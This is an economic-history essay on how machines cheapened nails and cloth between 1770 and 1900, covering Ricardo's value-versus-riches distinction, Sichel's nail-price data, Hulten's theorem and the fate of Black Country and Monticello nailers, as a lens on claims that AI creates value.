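# The mechanisation of nail and textile making, and what it suggests about claims that AI creates value

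## What value means, and how nails and cloth were made by hand

Between about 1770 and 1900, machines took over the making of nails, yarn and cloth, with Britain and the United States among the first countries to mechanise. Until then, people did this work by hand, usually at home or in a shed beside it. The economic historian Benjamin Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that spinning alone employed about 700,000 people in Britain by 1770, or 8 per cent of the population. The machines made the goods much cheaper and deprived many hand workers of their livelihoods, and people at the time argued over whether this was progress. Artificial intelligence has revived the argument. Writers who predict that AI will destroy jobs often cite the handloom weavers, as Humphries and Schneider observed in the *British Academy Review* in 2018.

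Much of the argument depends on what "value" means, and the word has more than one meaning. A modern nail looks much like a Roman one, but Harford (2023), in *What the price of an ancient Roman nail teaches us about value*, points out that the price has changed. When a Roman legion abandoned a fort in Scotland, it buried nearly a million nails, probably to keep the iron from the local Caledonians. Nobody would bother to do that now. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, found that nail prices fell about tenfold relative to consumer prices between the late 1700s and the middle of the twentieth century. In one ordinary sense, then, each nail lost nine-tenths of its value. Most people would still say that the nail machine created value, and they would also be right, in a different sense of the word.

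### Five things people call value

A claim that a technology creates value (a "value claim") often leaves out how the value is measured and who it is for. The measure may be exchange value, which is the amount of other goods that a good can be traded for in the market. Or it may be what the economist David Ricardo called riches, which is the quantity of useful things people have, regardless of their exchange value.

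Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid for a good and what they did pay. Someone who would have paid threepence for a nail but buys it for a penny has a surplus of twopence. Account books don't record this surplus, so anyone who wants a figure has to estimate it.

The other two measures, value added and profit, can be calculated from account books. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it paid other firms for materials and services. GDP, the usual measure of a country's output, is the sum of value added across the economy. Value added includes both wages and profits, so it can rise while one of them falls. Profit is what the owner keeps after paying all costs, including wages.

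These measures diverge widely over long periods. Sichel calculates that the nails Americans used in 1810 came to about 0.4 per cent of GDP, roughly the share that household purchases of computers take today. By 2017 the share for nails was below 0.01 per cent. It fell partly because the rest of the economy grew, but a good's share of GDP can also become negligible simply because the good gets cheaper, even if people use it as much as before.

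### Ricardo on value and riches

Ricardo distinguished the first two meanings in *Value and Riches, their Distinctive Properties*, a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Following Adam Smith, he defined riches as the "necessaries, conveniences, and amusements" of life. Value, for Ricardo, depends on how hard a thing is to make, which he measured by the labour it takes. A million workers therefore always produce the same value, whatever tools they have. Suppose new machinery lets some of them make 2,000 pairs of stockings with the labour that used to make 1,000. The country has twice as many stockings, but their total value is the same, so each pair is worth half as much as before.

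Shops and cupboards still hold stockings made before the invention, and those now have to sell at the new, lower price. If we include them, the society owns less value than it did the day before, even though it has more stockings.

Prices can also fail to show the gain at all. If stockings alone become twice as easy to make, two pairs trade for the yard of cloth that one pair used to buy. If cloth then becomes twice as easy to make, one pair buys a yard again. If the same happens to gold and everything else, every price returns to where it began, though people have twice as much of everything. Sichel's tenfold fall has the same limit because it is a fall in the real price, which is adjusted for the general cost of living. It shows how much the price of nails fell relative to other goods, but not how much easier all goods together became to get.

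In the chapter, Ricardo argued against the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who wrote that to produce is "to create value" by giving a thing utility, and that price measures the utility. People who now say that a technology creates value are using Say's phrase. Ricardo answered that a pound of gold might exchange for 2,000 times as much cloth as a pound of iron, but nobody thinks it 2,000 times as useful, and if usefulness set the price he would probably give more for the iron. His answer still seems sound, because a price is a poor guide to the most that buyers would have paid. Ricardo himself measured value by labour, but he conceded that he knew of no commodity that always takes the same labour to make, and later economists mostly gave up that measure. His distinction between market value and the quantity of useful things doesn't depend on it, since the two can still diverge.

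Value can even rise because people are worse off. Ricardo discusses Lord Lauderdale's example of one person gaining sole possession of the water supply. Water that used to be free now has a price, so the owner grows rich and everyone else is poorer by exactly what they pay. A large profit may therefore come from making things plentiful or from making them scarce, and we can't tell which from its size.

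In another of Ricardo's examples, wind or water replaces ten men who turn a corn mill. Flour gets cheaper, and society is richer by whatever the ten men can produce instead, provided they do produce something. Ricardo assumed that the funds to employ them would remain whole, though he later changed his mind about machinery and added a chapter on it to the third edition of the *Principles*.

### One nailer's day, by each measure

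In a hypothetical village, one nailer makes 100 nails a day and sells them at a penny each. Iron and fuel cost a tenth of a penny per nail. Then someone sets up a machine that lets one worker make 1,000 nails a day at the same cost of iron and fuel per nail. The price falls to a fifth of a penny, and the village buys all 1,000.

| Measure, for one day | By hand | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange value of one nail | 1 penny | 1/5 penny |
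| Riches | 100 nails | 1,000 nails |
| Revenue | 100 pence | 200 pence |
| Value added (revenue less iron and fuel) | 90 pence | 100 pence |
| Gain in consumer surplus | none | between 80 and 800 pence |
| Income of a nailer who still works by hand | 90 pence | 10 pence |

The range for consumer surplus is wide because the true figure depends on how badly people wanted more nails. Buyers save four-fifths of a penny on each of the 100 nails they used to buy, or 80 pence in total. They gain less on each of the other 900, because they would not have bought those at a penny. Each extra nail is worth between a fifth of a penny and a penny to its buyer. If these values are spread evenly over that range, the extra nails add 360 pence, for a total gain of 440.

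Value added hardly changes, much as Ricardo would have expected. A day's labour added 90 pence before and adds about the same now, with 10 pence left over towards the machine. But an equally correct calculation, which values both days' output at the old prices to remove the effect of the price change, gives 90 pence before and 900 now, a tenfold rise.

How the 100 pence is divided depends on who owns the machine. A nailer who owns it is 10 pence a day better off, before paying for it. A nailer who works it for somebody else at, say, 40 pence a day has lost more than half the old income. The other 60 pence goes to the owner, who pays for the machine out of it and keeps the rest as profit. A nailer in the next village who still makes nails by hand is worst off. The 100 nails are as good as before, but they now sell for 20 pence, and 10 of that goes on iron and fuel. This nailer's income has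 fallen by eight-ninths, although riches, revenue, value added and consumer surplus have all gone up.

### The nailer's forge

At Monticello, Thomas Jefferson's plantation in Virginia, up to a dozen enslaved boys and young men aged ten to twenty-one each made about 1,000 nails in a day of 10 to 14 hours, according to Monticello's *Nailmaking*. One of them, Moses Hern, heated an iron rod in the forge, hammered the end to a point on the anvil and notched the rod at the length he wanted. He then stuck the point into a header, a tool that held the nail upright, twisted off the rest of the rod, and flattened the top into a head with four blows.

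Making nails quickly was harder. Adam Smith, in *Of the Division of Labor*, the first chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), noted that one person blew the bellows, tended the fire, heated the iron and forged every part of the nail. A common smith with no practice at making nails made 200 or 300 bad ones a day. A smith who made nails as a sideline could make 800 or 1,000, and Adam Smith had seen boys who had never followed any other trade make more than 2,300. Sichel uses about a minute per nail as the skilled rate. The Monticello figures work out at 36 to 50 seconds per nail, and Smith's boys would have been more than twice as fast over the same hours. Differences in nail size presumably explain some of the spread, but any estimate of how many times faster a machine works still depends heavily on which nailer one compares it with.

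A nailer who makes a thousand nails a day makes far more than a remote district can use, which is why Smith thought the trade impossible in the inland Highlands. Nailers gathered where merchants could sell their nails. The main centre in England was the Black Country, the iron district west of Birmingham, where the workshop adjoined the house or stood close to it. Hopkins's *The Decline of the Family Work Unit in Black Country Nailing* describes how the whole family worked there. The father set the hours, and he might be the only one strong enough to work the largest oliver, a heavy treadle hammer, without help. His wife kept house, made nails, collected iron rod on Mondays and delivered the finished nails on Saturdays.

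Nailers lived on piece rates, a payment for each batch of output, and a buyer could pay them less without lowering the rate by requiring more nails in each batch. Cassell's *Britain at Work* (1902) gives figures from years when the hand trade was nearly finished. The middlemen, or "foggers", counted 1,150 nails as a thousand, and sometimes 1,200. At 1,200, a worker who rented a place in another nailer's shed and made 24,000 tacks in a hard week was paid for 20,000. At sixpence-halfpenny a thousand, that came to 10 shillings and 10 pence (a shilling was 12 pence), or 9 shillings and 7 pence after rent and fuel. The nailers also bore the loss when the iron turned out to be unsuitable.

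### The spinning wheel and the handloom

Cloth-making ran on the putting-out system. The economic historian Joyce Burnette explains that few textile workers could afford raw materials, so a merchant supplied them, the family processed them at home, and the merchant paid by the piece when the family returned the finished work. Workers decided when to work, but the merchant had more say over their pay and could cut it when the market was bad. Thomas Griggs, an Essex clothier of the 1740s and 1750s, routinely did so. Humphries and Schneider report in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* that in one of his account books the standard rate for spinning was around 10 pence a pound, while the rate he paid was just over 7.

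Spinners were nearly all women and children. The wheel supplied the turning power, and the spinner's fingers drew out the fibre and controlled the twist that made it into yarn. Humphries and Schneider found in the records of workhouses, spinning schools and merchants that only the very best spinners managed four pounds a week, less than the rate of about a pound a day that historians had long assumed. A Widow Watson, who appears in Griggs's cash book for 1758 and 1759, brought in 63 pounds of yarn over 32 weeks, mostly a pound at a time. The average in that book was 3.36 pounds a week, which at 7 pence a pound would have earned about two shillings.

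A Macmillan history textbook estimates that one weaver used as much yarn as four or five spinners made, so merchants had to look beyond the weaver's own family for thread. At home the man usually ran the loom while women and children wound bobbins and prepared the warp, the lengthwise threads. These threads had to go onto a roller and through the healds, which raise and lower them. The weaver then brushed them with flour-and-water paste so they would stand the strain. Pasting the warp and waiting for it to dry took almost a third of a weaver's time, according to Cottontown's *The Handloom Era Domestic Textile Production*.

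Weaving was a short cycle, repeated all day. The weaver pressed a treadle to raise every second warp thread, then threw the shuttle through the gap with the right hand and caught it with the left. The shuttle carried the weft, the crosswise thread. The weaver then swung the lathe, a frame that hung from the top of the loom, to push the new thread against the finished cloth. The other treadle raised the other warp threads, and the weaver threw the shuttle back. John Kay's flying shuttle, which the weaver knocked across the loom instead of throwing, was the first large change to this routine in centuries.

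### The main machines

A new machine often took over only part of a job. The nail cutter that Jefferson acquired in 1796 chopped strips of iron into lengths, but Hern still made each head by hand. Machines also came into general use long after they were invented. *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) follows the power loom's introduction in Lancashire from 1815 to 1850, starting thirty years after the first patent.

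| Date | Machine or change | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1733 | Kay's flying shuttle | The weaver no longer throws and catches the shuttle |
| about 1764 | James Hargreaves's spinning jenny | One person spins several threads at once |
| 1769 | Richard Arkwright's water frame | Rollers draw out the fibre, and a water wheel drives them |
| 1770s–1780s | First American patents for cut nails | A blade shears nails from a strip of iron |
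| 1779 | Samuel Crompton's spinning mule | One machine spins fine yarn on many spindles |
| 1785 | Edmund Cartwright's first power loom patent | Water or steam begins to replace the weaver's hands and feet |
| about 1820 | Forged nails fade from the American market | Cut nails take their place |
| 1860s | Better nail machines in Britain | Black Country hand nailers face serious competition |
| 1877 | First American patent for wire nails | A machine cuts, points and heads nails from a coil of wire |
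| 1880s–1890s | Steel replaces iron in nails | Wire nails overtake cut nails |

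## How machines made nails cheaper

A nailer worked from iron rod, which a slitting mill cut lengthwise from a plate of wrought iron. In the United States of the 1790s the mill charged about a cent a pound, when nails sold for 10 to 14 cents a pound, and about 8 per cent of the iron went to waste. The machines that replaced the nailer did not need rod. Loveday (1979), in *The Cut Nail Industry 1776-1890*, traces the idea to Jeremiah Wilkinson of Rhode Island, who in 1775 was making tacks for textile cards, the toothed brushes that straighten fibres before spinning. Wilkinson sheared thin slivers off the end of an iron plate, and nail makers nearby copied him.

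### The cut-nail machine

A workman first cut the plate into strips as wide as the nail was to be long. He then fed the end of a strip into a machine with a fixed bed and a moving blade, which sheared off one nail blank with each stroke. Because a blank with parallel sides would have no point, the blade struck at a slight angle, which left the end of the strip slanted. The workman then turned the strip over so that the end slanted the other way, and the next stroke both cut and pointed the nail by shearing off a wedge, thick at the top and narrow at the bottom.

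The blank still needed a head. A vise had to grip it while a hammer flattened the thick end, and for decades no machine did this well. Nathan Read, a Massachusetts nail maker, reported in 1797 that his cutter made about 10,000 nails a day and that another of his machines fed itself and headed the nails "without any manual labor". A minister who visited Read's works in 1810 found workers heading the nails by hand, because hand heading was faster and better than any machine yet invented. Early heading machines gripped the blank by its narrow sides and crushed it. Later ones turned the blank 90 degrees first, so the vise closed on the wider faces.

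Loveday examined about 4,000 old nails for the marks of these vises and concluded that machine heading became common only in the 1830s. Price data support that date. Nails cost just under 10 cents a pound from 1820 to 1825, and 5 cents by 1835. The price of pig iron fell by 35 per cent over the period, which can't by itself explain a fall of nearly half in the price of nails. While workers still had to head every nail by hand, faster cutting could lower the price only to a limited extent. Workers fed the machines by hand for even longer. The mills of the upper Ohio Valley, which became the largest producers, did not use automatic feeders until after 1875, because the feeders wasted iron.

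Early cut nails also snapped when carpenters tried to clinch them, which means driving a nail right through the wood and bending the tip over on the far side so that it can't pull out. Wrought iron has a grain, as wood does, and it ran along the shank of a forged nail but across the shank of an early cut nail. Carpenters therefore kept buying forged nails for jobs such as fixing the battens of a door. Nailmakers solved the problem by using iron plate whose grain ran across the strip, and so along the nail. Loveday credits this to a machine for working wrought iron that Henry Burden of Troy, New York, invented in 1836, though the timeline in Sichel's appendix dates the improved plate to the 1820s. By 1870 forged nails made up less than 5 per cent of American output.

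### The wire-nail machine

A wire-nail machine starts from a coil of drawn wire. It cuts off a length, sharpens one end, puts a head on the other, and pulls in more wire for the next nail. Nobody has to turn anything over, and the machine can run as long as the coil lasts. A typical one now makes 300 to 450 nails a minute, and the newest make 2,000.

Wire nails were cheaper than cut nails but held less firmly. A cut nail is a tapered wedge that grips the wood, and it takes roughly twice as much force to pull out as a round wire nail of the same length. In 1897 the Sears catalogue offered a 100-pound keg of two-inch wire nails for $1.85 and a keg of cut nails for $1.80. Wire nails are thinner, so their keg held about 15,000 nails and the other about 8,500. Freight from Chicago to Boston added 39 cents to either keg. On these figures from Sichel, a builder in Boston paid about 15 cents a thousand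 for wire nails and 26 cents for cut ones. If he needed the extra grip, half as many cut nails would have held about as well for slightly less money, but wire nails held well enough for most work.

### Three centuries of nail prices

Sichel's price series begins in 1695 with the purchase records of Greenwich Hospital in England. From the late 1700s it uses American wholesale prices, first from Philadelphia and then from New York, followed by a Pennsylvania nail manufacturer's prices up to 1890 and US government statistics after that. Nearly all these sources give prices per pound. Sichel converted these to the price of a single two-inch nail, counting 85 forged or cut nails to the pound and 150 or more wire nails, and then adjusted for the general cost of living.

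Forged, cut and wire nails of the same length are still different goods, so Sichel linked their three price series. He assumed that when two kinds were on sale in the same year, their prices reflected their quality, so that a nail at two-thirds of the price was two-thirds as good. He therefore ignored the price gap between kinds and used only the percentage changes within each kind. The method is standard, but it probably understates the fall in nail prices. If a cheaper wire nail did the job just as well, builders made a real saving that the linked series leaves out.

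The linked price fell by 1.6 per cent a year from 1792 to 1930, or about 90 per cent in total. Most of the fall came in two stretches, from the early 1820s to 1860 and from the early 1880s to about 1930. The total depends on the starting date. An earlier version of the study, *The Price of Nails since 1700*, reported a roughly fifteenfold fall from the mid-1700s, when nails were unusually expensive.

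The real price has risen since the 1930s. By 2018 it was roughly four times its 1930 level and a little under half its 1790 level. More expensive steel explains part of the rise, but Sichel suspects that the official figures overstate it. Imports supplied about 70 per cent of the American nail market by the 1980s, and the remaining American makers turned to specialised nails, so the figures no longer track the price of the plain two-inch nail. The real price of imported nails, screws and similar hardware fell by nearly 60 per cent between 1974 and 2018.

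Builders also pay for driving the nail. In a trial, Sichel drove 6 nails a minute with a hammer and 20 with a nail gun. At 2020 prices and wages, a nail in the wall cost 7.7 cents with the hammer and 3.6 cents with the gun, although nails packed for the gun cost about twice as much as loose ones.

### Where the fall in price came from

To find out why nails got cheaper, Sichel used an equation that ties the price of a good to the prices of whatever goes into it. In words, the yearly change in the price of nails equals the change in the price of each input, weighted by that input's share of costs, minus the growth in multifactor productivity. (Multifactor productivity is output growth that the growth in measured inputs does not explain.) In symbols:

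p = sₖr + sₗw + sₑe + sₘm + sᵥv − a

Here p is the yearly percentage change in the real price of nails, and r, w, e, m and v are the changes in the real cost of capital, labour, energy, materials and purchased services (such as repairs). Each s is that input's share of total costs, and a is the growth in multifactor productivity. If iron makes up half the cost of a nail and gets 2 per cent cheaper, the nail gets 1 per cent cheaper. If the factory also makes 3 per cent more nails from the same inputs, the price falls by about 4 per cent in all.

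The table gives Sichel's results in percentage points per year. A minus sign means the item pushed the price down. Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Years | Real price of nails | Materials | Labour | Purchased services | Capital and energy | Multifactor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1791–1820 | −0.37 | −0.04 | +0.66 | +0.49 | +0.04 | −1.51 |
| 1821–1860 | −1.89 | −0.75 | +0.84 | +0.62 | 0.00 | −2.60 |
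| 1861–1880 | +0.45 | −0.11 | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 1881–1930 | −2.89 | −1.30 | +0.62 | +0.23 | −0.14 | −2.31 |
| 1931–2018 | +1.60 | +0.31 | +0.75 | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.48 |

The price of nails fell by about nine-tenths between 1791 and 1930, through the combined effect of three changes. Productivity growth alone would have cut the price to about a fourteenth of its 1791 level, and cheaper iron and steel alone would have cut it to a little over a third. More expensive labour and services alone would have quadrupled it.

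Sichel calculated multifactor productivity indirectly, as a residual, from the price of nails and the prices and cost shares of the inputs. It therefore includes any errors in those figures as well as any improvements they miss. Sichel regards the cost shares as the weakest part of the calculation. The shares for 1850 come from seven firms in that year's census, and those for the hand-forging era come from the three of those firms that still worked by hand. He therefore repeated the calculation with the 1949 shares applied to all earlier years, and the pattern hardly changed.

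The capital term reflects only changes in the cost of using a given amount of equipment, so its small size doesn't mean that machines contributed little to the fall in nail prices. When a manufacturer replaced ten hammers and anvils with one cutter, the general price of equipment didn't change, and the labour saved was counted in the productivity residual. Sichel checked what would happen if equipment had become cheaper by 4 percentage points more each year than his sources indicate. Because capital was only about a tenth of costs, this moved just 0.4 points a year from productivity to capital. The check allows for better value for money in equipment, but it can't separate the effect of inventing the nail cutter from that of everything else that changed when nail making moved into factories.

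### How much of the gain came from powered machines

That requires evidence on single tasks, which the US government collected in the 1890s. Congress had asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to compare hand work with machine work before the people who remembered the old methods died. According to Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, his agents found one workshop that made each of 626 manufactured goods by hand and one factory that made it by machine. They listed every step in order, with the tools, the source of power and the time it took. A pair of men's laced shoes took 72 steps by hand and 173 in the factory, 80 of which used steam. The report, *Hand and Machine Labor*, ran to almost 1,600 pages, and Wright's staff had no means of adding up all the data.

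More than a century later, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) did so in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, comparing 4,405 operations that both methods included. On average, the factory needed 17 per cent of the workshop's labour time, which makes its labour almost six times as productive. Steam or water drove only 55 per cent of these operations in the factories, but the other 45 per cent had also got faster.

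To isolate the effect of power, the three economists compared powered and unpowered operations in making the same product. Power cut the time an operation took by a further 65 per cent. Averaged over all operations, including those without power, this explains 32.5 per cent of the logarithm of the gap between factory and workshop. By these estimates, even without any power the factories would have been a little over three times as fast as the workshops, and power multiplied their speed by about 1.8.

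Even a third may be too high, because owners would have brought in power first where they expected it to save the most time. To allow for this, Atack and colleagues gave a specialist in the history of technology only the words for each kind of work and asked which kinds could have been mechanised by 1900. The specialist put "cutting" and "sewing" in the group that could, and "overseeing" and "finishing" in the group that could not. Using only this sorting to predict where the factories had power, Atack and colleagues estimated power's contribution at 23.5 per cent, though the estimate is uncertain enough that a third could still be right.

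The division of labour accounts for another 16 per cent or so. Adam Smith described this effect in a pin workshop, where ten men who divided the job made 48,000 pins a day. Production in large batches and shorter working days each account for 2 or 3 per cent. Atack and colleagues acknowledge that these smaller figures are only correlations. About a third of the gap remains unexplained.

Sichel relies on this work when he suggests that specialised labour and better organisation explain much of the residual in nail making, but it only partly supports him. Atack and colleagues call an operation mechanised only if steam or water drove it, so they would count a hand-turned nail cutter as unmechanised and attribute the time it saved to other causes. Their estimate of a third is also an average for hundreds of goods that Wright's staff did not choose at random, and the records of hand work are on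 average 27 years older than those of machine work. For nails the gap was 84 years, because the report compared hand work of 1813 with machine work of 1897. One machine did nearly all the work of making a nail, so machinery may well have mattered more for nails than for shoes.

### Why the price fell less than the labour

Sichel also calculates that a worker now makes 3,500 times as many nails a minute as a smith did at the forge. He assumes that a skilled smith made one nail a minute, and that a worker today minds seven machines that each make 500 a minute.

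The last assumption is the doubtful one. Smith saw boys who each made more than 2,300 nails a day, which is nearly four a minute over ten hours or just over three over twelve. The modern worker is 900 to 1,100 times as productive as they were. Jefferson's Farm Book, in Monticello's transcription, has a hired man making 1,000 nails a day and a boy making 500 after six months' practice and 800 after a year. The modern worker is about 2,500 times as productive as the hired man, assuming a twelve-hour day. Nail size can't account for the whole difference between Smith's boys and Jefferson's nailers, because the daily tasks Jefferson noted for a grown man ranged from about 720 of the larger nails to only 1,500 tacks. Smith's boys seem the fairest comparison with someone who minds nail machines all day, because they made nails full time. A multiple of roughly 1,000 is therefore safer than 3,500.

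Either figure is far larger than the tenfold fall in price, mainly because labour was only ever part of what a nail cost. Sichel estimates that in 1790 labour made up about 34 per cent of the cost, iron 36 per cent, and purchased services most of the rest. On those figures, a machine that makes a worker ten times as productive saves nine-tenths of the labour cost and so cuts the price by 31 per cent, while one that makes the worker a thousand times as productive cuts it by 34 per cent. The labour share in 1790 is uncertain, and figures in the *Hand and Machine Labor* report imply that it was about half or more. But even at half, eliminating the labour cost entirely would only have halved the price.

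For the price to fall from there to a tenth, nail makers needed cheaper iron and savings on everything else they paid for. Wages rose in the meantime, so each remaining hour of labour cost more. The count of nails per worker-minute also leaves out the people who make the steel, wire and machines, whose wages the price has to cover.

The same difference was already visible in the first half of the nineteenth century. Loveday estimates that a worker in the American nail industry produced 4,200 to 5,000 pounds of nails a year in the decade after 1810 and 39,511 pounds in 1850. By these estimates, output per worker rose eight- or ninefold, though the earlier figure depends on a guess at how many people the trade employed. From 1821 to 1860, the real price of nails fell by a little more than half.

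### What cheaper nails were worth to the country

If Americans spent 0.4 per cent of GDP on nails in 1810, the same nails at a tenth of the price would have cost them 0.04 per cent. Buyers would have saved 0.36 per cent of GDP a year, about what the country produced in a day and a third. The 0.4 per cent figure is rough, because the only record for 1810 covers domestic production and Sichel "arbitrarily doubled" it to allow for imports. If there were no imports, the saving would be 0.18 per cent.

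The calculation follows a general rule that the gain from making something cheaper is roughly its share of spending times the proportional saving. The version for a whole economy is called Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten, and economists now apply it to AI. When an industry becomes slightly more productive, the country's total output rises by the industry's sales as a share of GDP, multiplied by the improvement. If nails are 0.4 per cent of GDP and nail makers need 10 per cent less of everything, output rises by 0.04 per cent. This assumes that the labour and iron no longer needed for nails will make other things worth as much as that labour and iron cost, which requires competitive markets in which people and materials do move to other uses. The calculation includes hand nailers who lost their trade only as labour available for other work.

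The theorem applies to small improvements, and a tenfold fall in price isn't small. One way to handle this is to apply the theorem in many small steps, updating nails' share of spending at each one. If people buy the same number of nails throughout, the steps add up to 0.36 per cent of GDP, as before. If they keep spending 0.4 per cent of their income on nails and buy more as the price falls, the total is 0.4 times the natural logarithm of ten, or 0.92 per cent. Americans did buy more. According to Loveday, they used 2.18 pounds of nails per head in 1810 and 9.61 pounds in 1880, although growth in construction would have raised the figure somewhat at any price.

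Many of the extra nails went into a new kind of house, the balloon frame, which American builders developed in the nineteenth century. Builders had traditionally fitted heavy posts and beams together with carved joints. The walls of a balloon frame instead consist of many light studs, typically two inches by four today, which carry the weight of the building. It takes a great many nails to hold them together. Sichel argues that this method became practical only once nails were cheap enough. Loveday adds that workers without a carpenter's training could put up such a building quickly.

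Construction, including improvements to farms, came to about 16 per cent of American GDP in 1839. Neither Sichel nor Loveday estimates how much the balloon frame saved. If it cut the cost of all construction by even a twentieth, the country saved 0.8 per cent of GDP, more than twice what it saved on nails in 1810. Only part of that saving would be due to nails, since the balloon frame also needed sawmills that cut timber to standard sizes, and Loveday warns that the link between nails and the balloon frame is still partly conjecture.

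We also cannot simply add the saving on carpentry to the gain from cheaper nails. Builders buy the extra nails because they save on carpentry, so a complete measure of the consumer surplus on nails would already include that saving. A single calculation using the 1810 spending share leaves it out, because that share reflects how people built when nails were expensive.

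## What happened to the people who made nails

Under Hulten's theorem, the whole saving from cheaper nails counts only if the people who used to make them go on to produce something worth as much. In the Black Country, nailers took about fifty years to move into such work, and many never did. At Monticello the nailers were enslaved, and Jefferson decided what they did next. Around Wheeling, West Virginia, nail machines created a skilled and well-paid trade that lasted until the mill owners broke it in the 1880s.

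### Counting the Black Country nailers

Accounts of the Black Country often put the number of nailers at 50,000. Sedgley Manor, a local history website that draws on Arthur Willetts's book *The Black Country Nail Trade*, gives this as an estimate for 1830. It counts the men, women and children who worked for about fifty nailmasters, the merchants who supplied iron rod and bought the finished nails. The website cites no source for the estimate. Hebert, in *The Engineer's And Mechanic's Encyclopaedia*, put the number around Birmingham at more than 60,000.

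Hopkins's *Working Conditions in Victorian Stourbridge* instead used the 1851 census returns, though only for one district. Stourbridge and the villages around it had 2,118 nailers, about 30 per cent of everyone in the main occupations. Of the nailers, 173 were under thirteen, nearly half of all the children that age in those occupations. The popular figure of 50,000 nailers would require 24 such districts, so it is best read as a rough guide to the size of the trade.

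The census also casts doubt on Sedgley Manor's statement that women dominated nailing from about 1850. In Stourbridge 1,139 of the nailers were male and 979 female. The enumerators seem to have recorded wives' work properly, since in the nailing villages they nearly always listed a nailer's wife as a nailer too.

### The distress of 1842

Birmingham manufacturers began making cut nails in 1811 and were making them in large numbers by 1830. Sedgley Manor attributes the nailers' distress in the 1840s to these nails and to hand-made nails from Belgium. Hopkins dates both threats later. He says machines did no serious damage until the 1860s, and cheap nails from Belgium and Germany were arriving by the 1880s. His dates are probably more reliable, because he worked from factory inspectors' reports and parliamentary inquiries as well as the census.

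If he is right, nailers were starving a generation before machines seriously threatened their sales at home. Machines may have hurt them earlier by taking their exports. The American colonies had been a large market in the eighteenth century, and by about 1820 cut nails had mostly replaced forged ones in the United States. But the local accounts of 1842 describe a slump in a trade that already had too many workers.

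In April of that year, magistrates at Bromsgrove urged the road surveyor to hire as many nailers as he could, because the town could not let them starve. The nailmasters cut piece rates by 20 per cent in response to the slump. Just over a week later, several thousand nailers who wanted better rates marched on Dudley, where the masters were due to meet. They took some masters prisoner on the way and slashed the bellows of any hand nailer they found at work. Cavalry broke up the crowd.

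The nailmasters agreed a list of piece rates every quarter, but many then paid less than the list to undercut one another. When a warehouse held too many nails of one kind, its owner might provoke a strike in the district that made them. Once he had sold the stock, he could play that district off against another and cut the rate again. Nailers found it hard to resist because they worked in scattered sheds and many rented both house and shed from the master.

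### How the foggers paid

When a nailmaster stopped supplying iron, because trade was slack or he was unhappy with the work, the nailer had to go to a fogger. Foggers bought nails below the list price and sold them to the nailmasters when trade revived. According to Sedgley Manor, a fogger usually kept three sets of scales: one for the iron he gave out, one for the nails he took in, and an accurate set for the inspector.

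Nailmasters counted a nailer's 1,200 nails as a thousand, but when they sold nails they passed off between 750 and 960 as a thousand, depending on the kind. A master could therefore sell a nailer's 1,200 nails as 1,250 to 1,600. Regular buyers presumably knew this and offered less per "thousand", so the difference was not all profit.

Many foggers also kept a shop or a public house and paid in goods, a practice known as truck. It was illegal, but it lasted in the Black Country into the twentieth century. In March 1842 a nailer called Benjamin Bache took ten shillings' worth of nails to a dealer called Smith, who refused to pay in money. Bache's wife collected flour, sugar, bacon and butter worth four shillings and ten pence, then had to sell some of it at a loss to pay the rent. Bache drank the other five shillings or so at Smith's beerhouse over several days. Magistrates fined Smith £5,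 ten times what the nails were worth. A month later Bache joined the riot, and the court gave him four months' hard labour.

### Why the hand trade took so long to die

A hand nailer had little to pay for except iron, fuel and rent, so when machines pushed the price down, the family could stay in business by accepting less for each nail and working longer. In a circular of 1882, a union calculated that a thousand horseshoe nails of one size cost 4 shillings and 9 pence when made by machine and 4 shillings and 4 pence when made by hand, of which the nailer received 2 shillings and 3½ pence. Seventy years after Birmingham's first cut nails, hand work was still cheaper for this kind of nail because the people who did it earned so little. The union asked for threepence more, and the employers refused to go to arbitration.

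The decline was not steady either. During the boom of the 1870s, masters at Bromsgrove raised pay by 10 per cent, and nailers in other districts demanded the same. Eliza Tinsley, the best-known nailmaster, built up a firm that still employed more than 4,000 people just before she died in 1882.

Few nailers had grown up expecting to do anything else. In Lye, a nailing village near Stourbridge, 82 per cent of the inhabitants in 1851 had been born there, compared with 55 per cent in Stourbridge. Nailers learned the work at home as children, married young and often married other nailers. They could also choose their hours. Many took Monday off, then towards the end of the week worked from as early as five in the morning until as late as ten at night.

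Families stopped working as a unit as their members left the trade at different times. Hopkins found that in most families the men went first, into coal mines or workshops that made hollow-ware, such as buckets and pans. Children left because of changes in the law. From 1867 nobody could employ a child under eight in a workshop, and children under thirteen could work only six and a half hours a day. The Education Acts of 1870, 1876 and 1880 then gradually moved them into school. By 1893, according to the local factory inspector, no children were learning to make nails by hand.

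Women stayed in the trade longest. The local mines employed no women underground, and few married women in the district had full-time work outside the home. They also had to make up for the children's lost labour. The law limited a woman's working day to ten and a half hours, but inspectors did not visit sheds where only a husband and wife worked. A woman who rented her own place at a forge counted as its occupier, so nobody could prosecute her for exceeding the limit.

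In local marriage registers, which record the occupations of grooms and of the couples' fathers, nailers fell from 20 per cent of the men in the main trades in 1861 to 3 per cent in 1911. From 1911 to 1913, only one groom was a nailer, and he was 70. By then the trade was disappearing because young people would not enter it, and by 1914 a few hundred nailers were left in the whole Black Country.

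Hopkins argues that schooling and limits on working hours may have done as much as cheap machine-made nails to break up the family workshop. He concludes that the end of the workshop could only have benefited the people in it, especially the women and children. That seems right for children who went to school and for women who found factory work. But the benefit came late. Between the 1860s and the 1890s, competition from machines lengthened the working week for those still making nails by hand, and Hopkins calls nailing the most wretched trade in the Black Country by that time.

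### Jefferson's nailery

Jefferson set up his nailery in 1794 to bring in cash while he restored farmland that years of tobacco planting had exhausted. Under his rule, as Monticello quotes it, enslaved boys made nails from age 10 to 16 and then went to the fields or learned a trade. Nine boys, aged 10 to 15, worked there in the first year.

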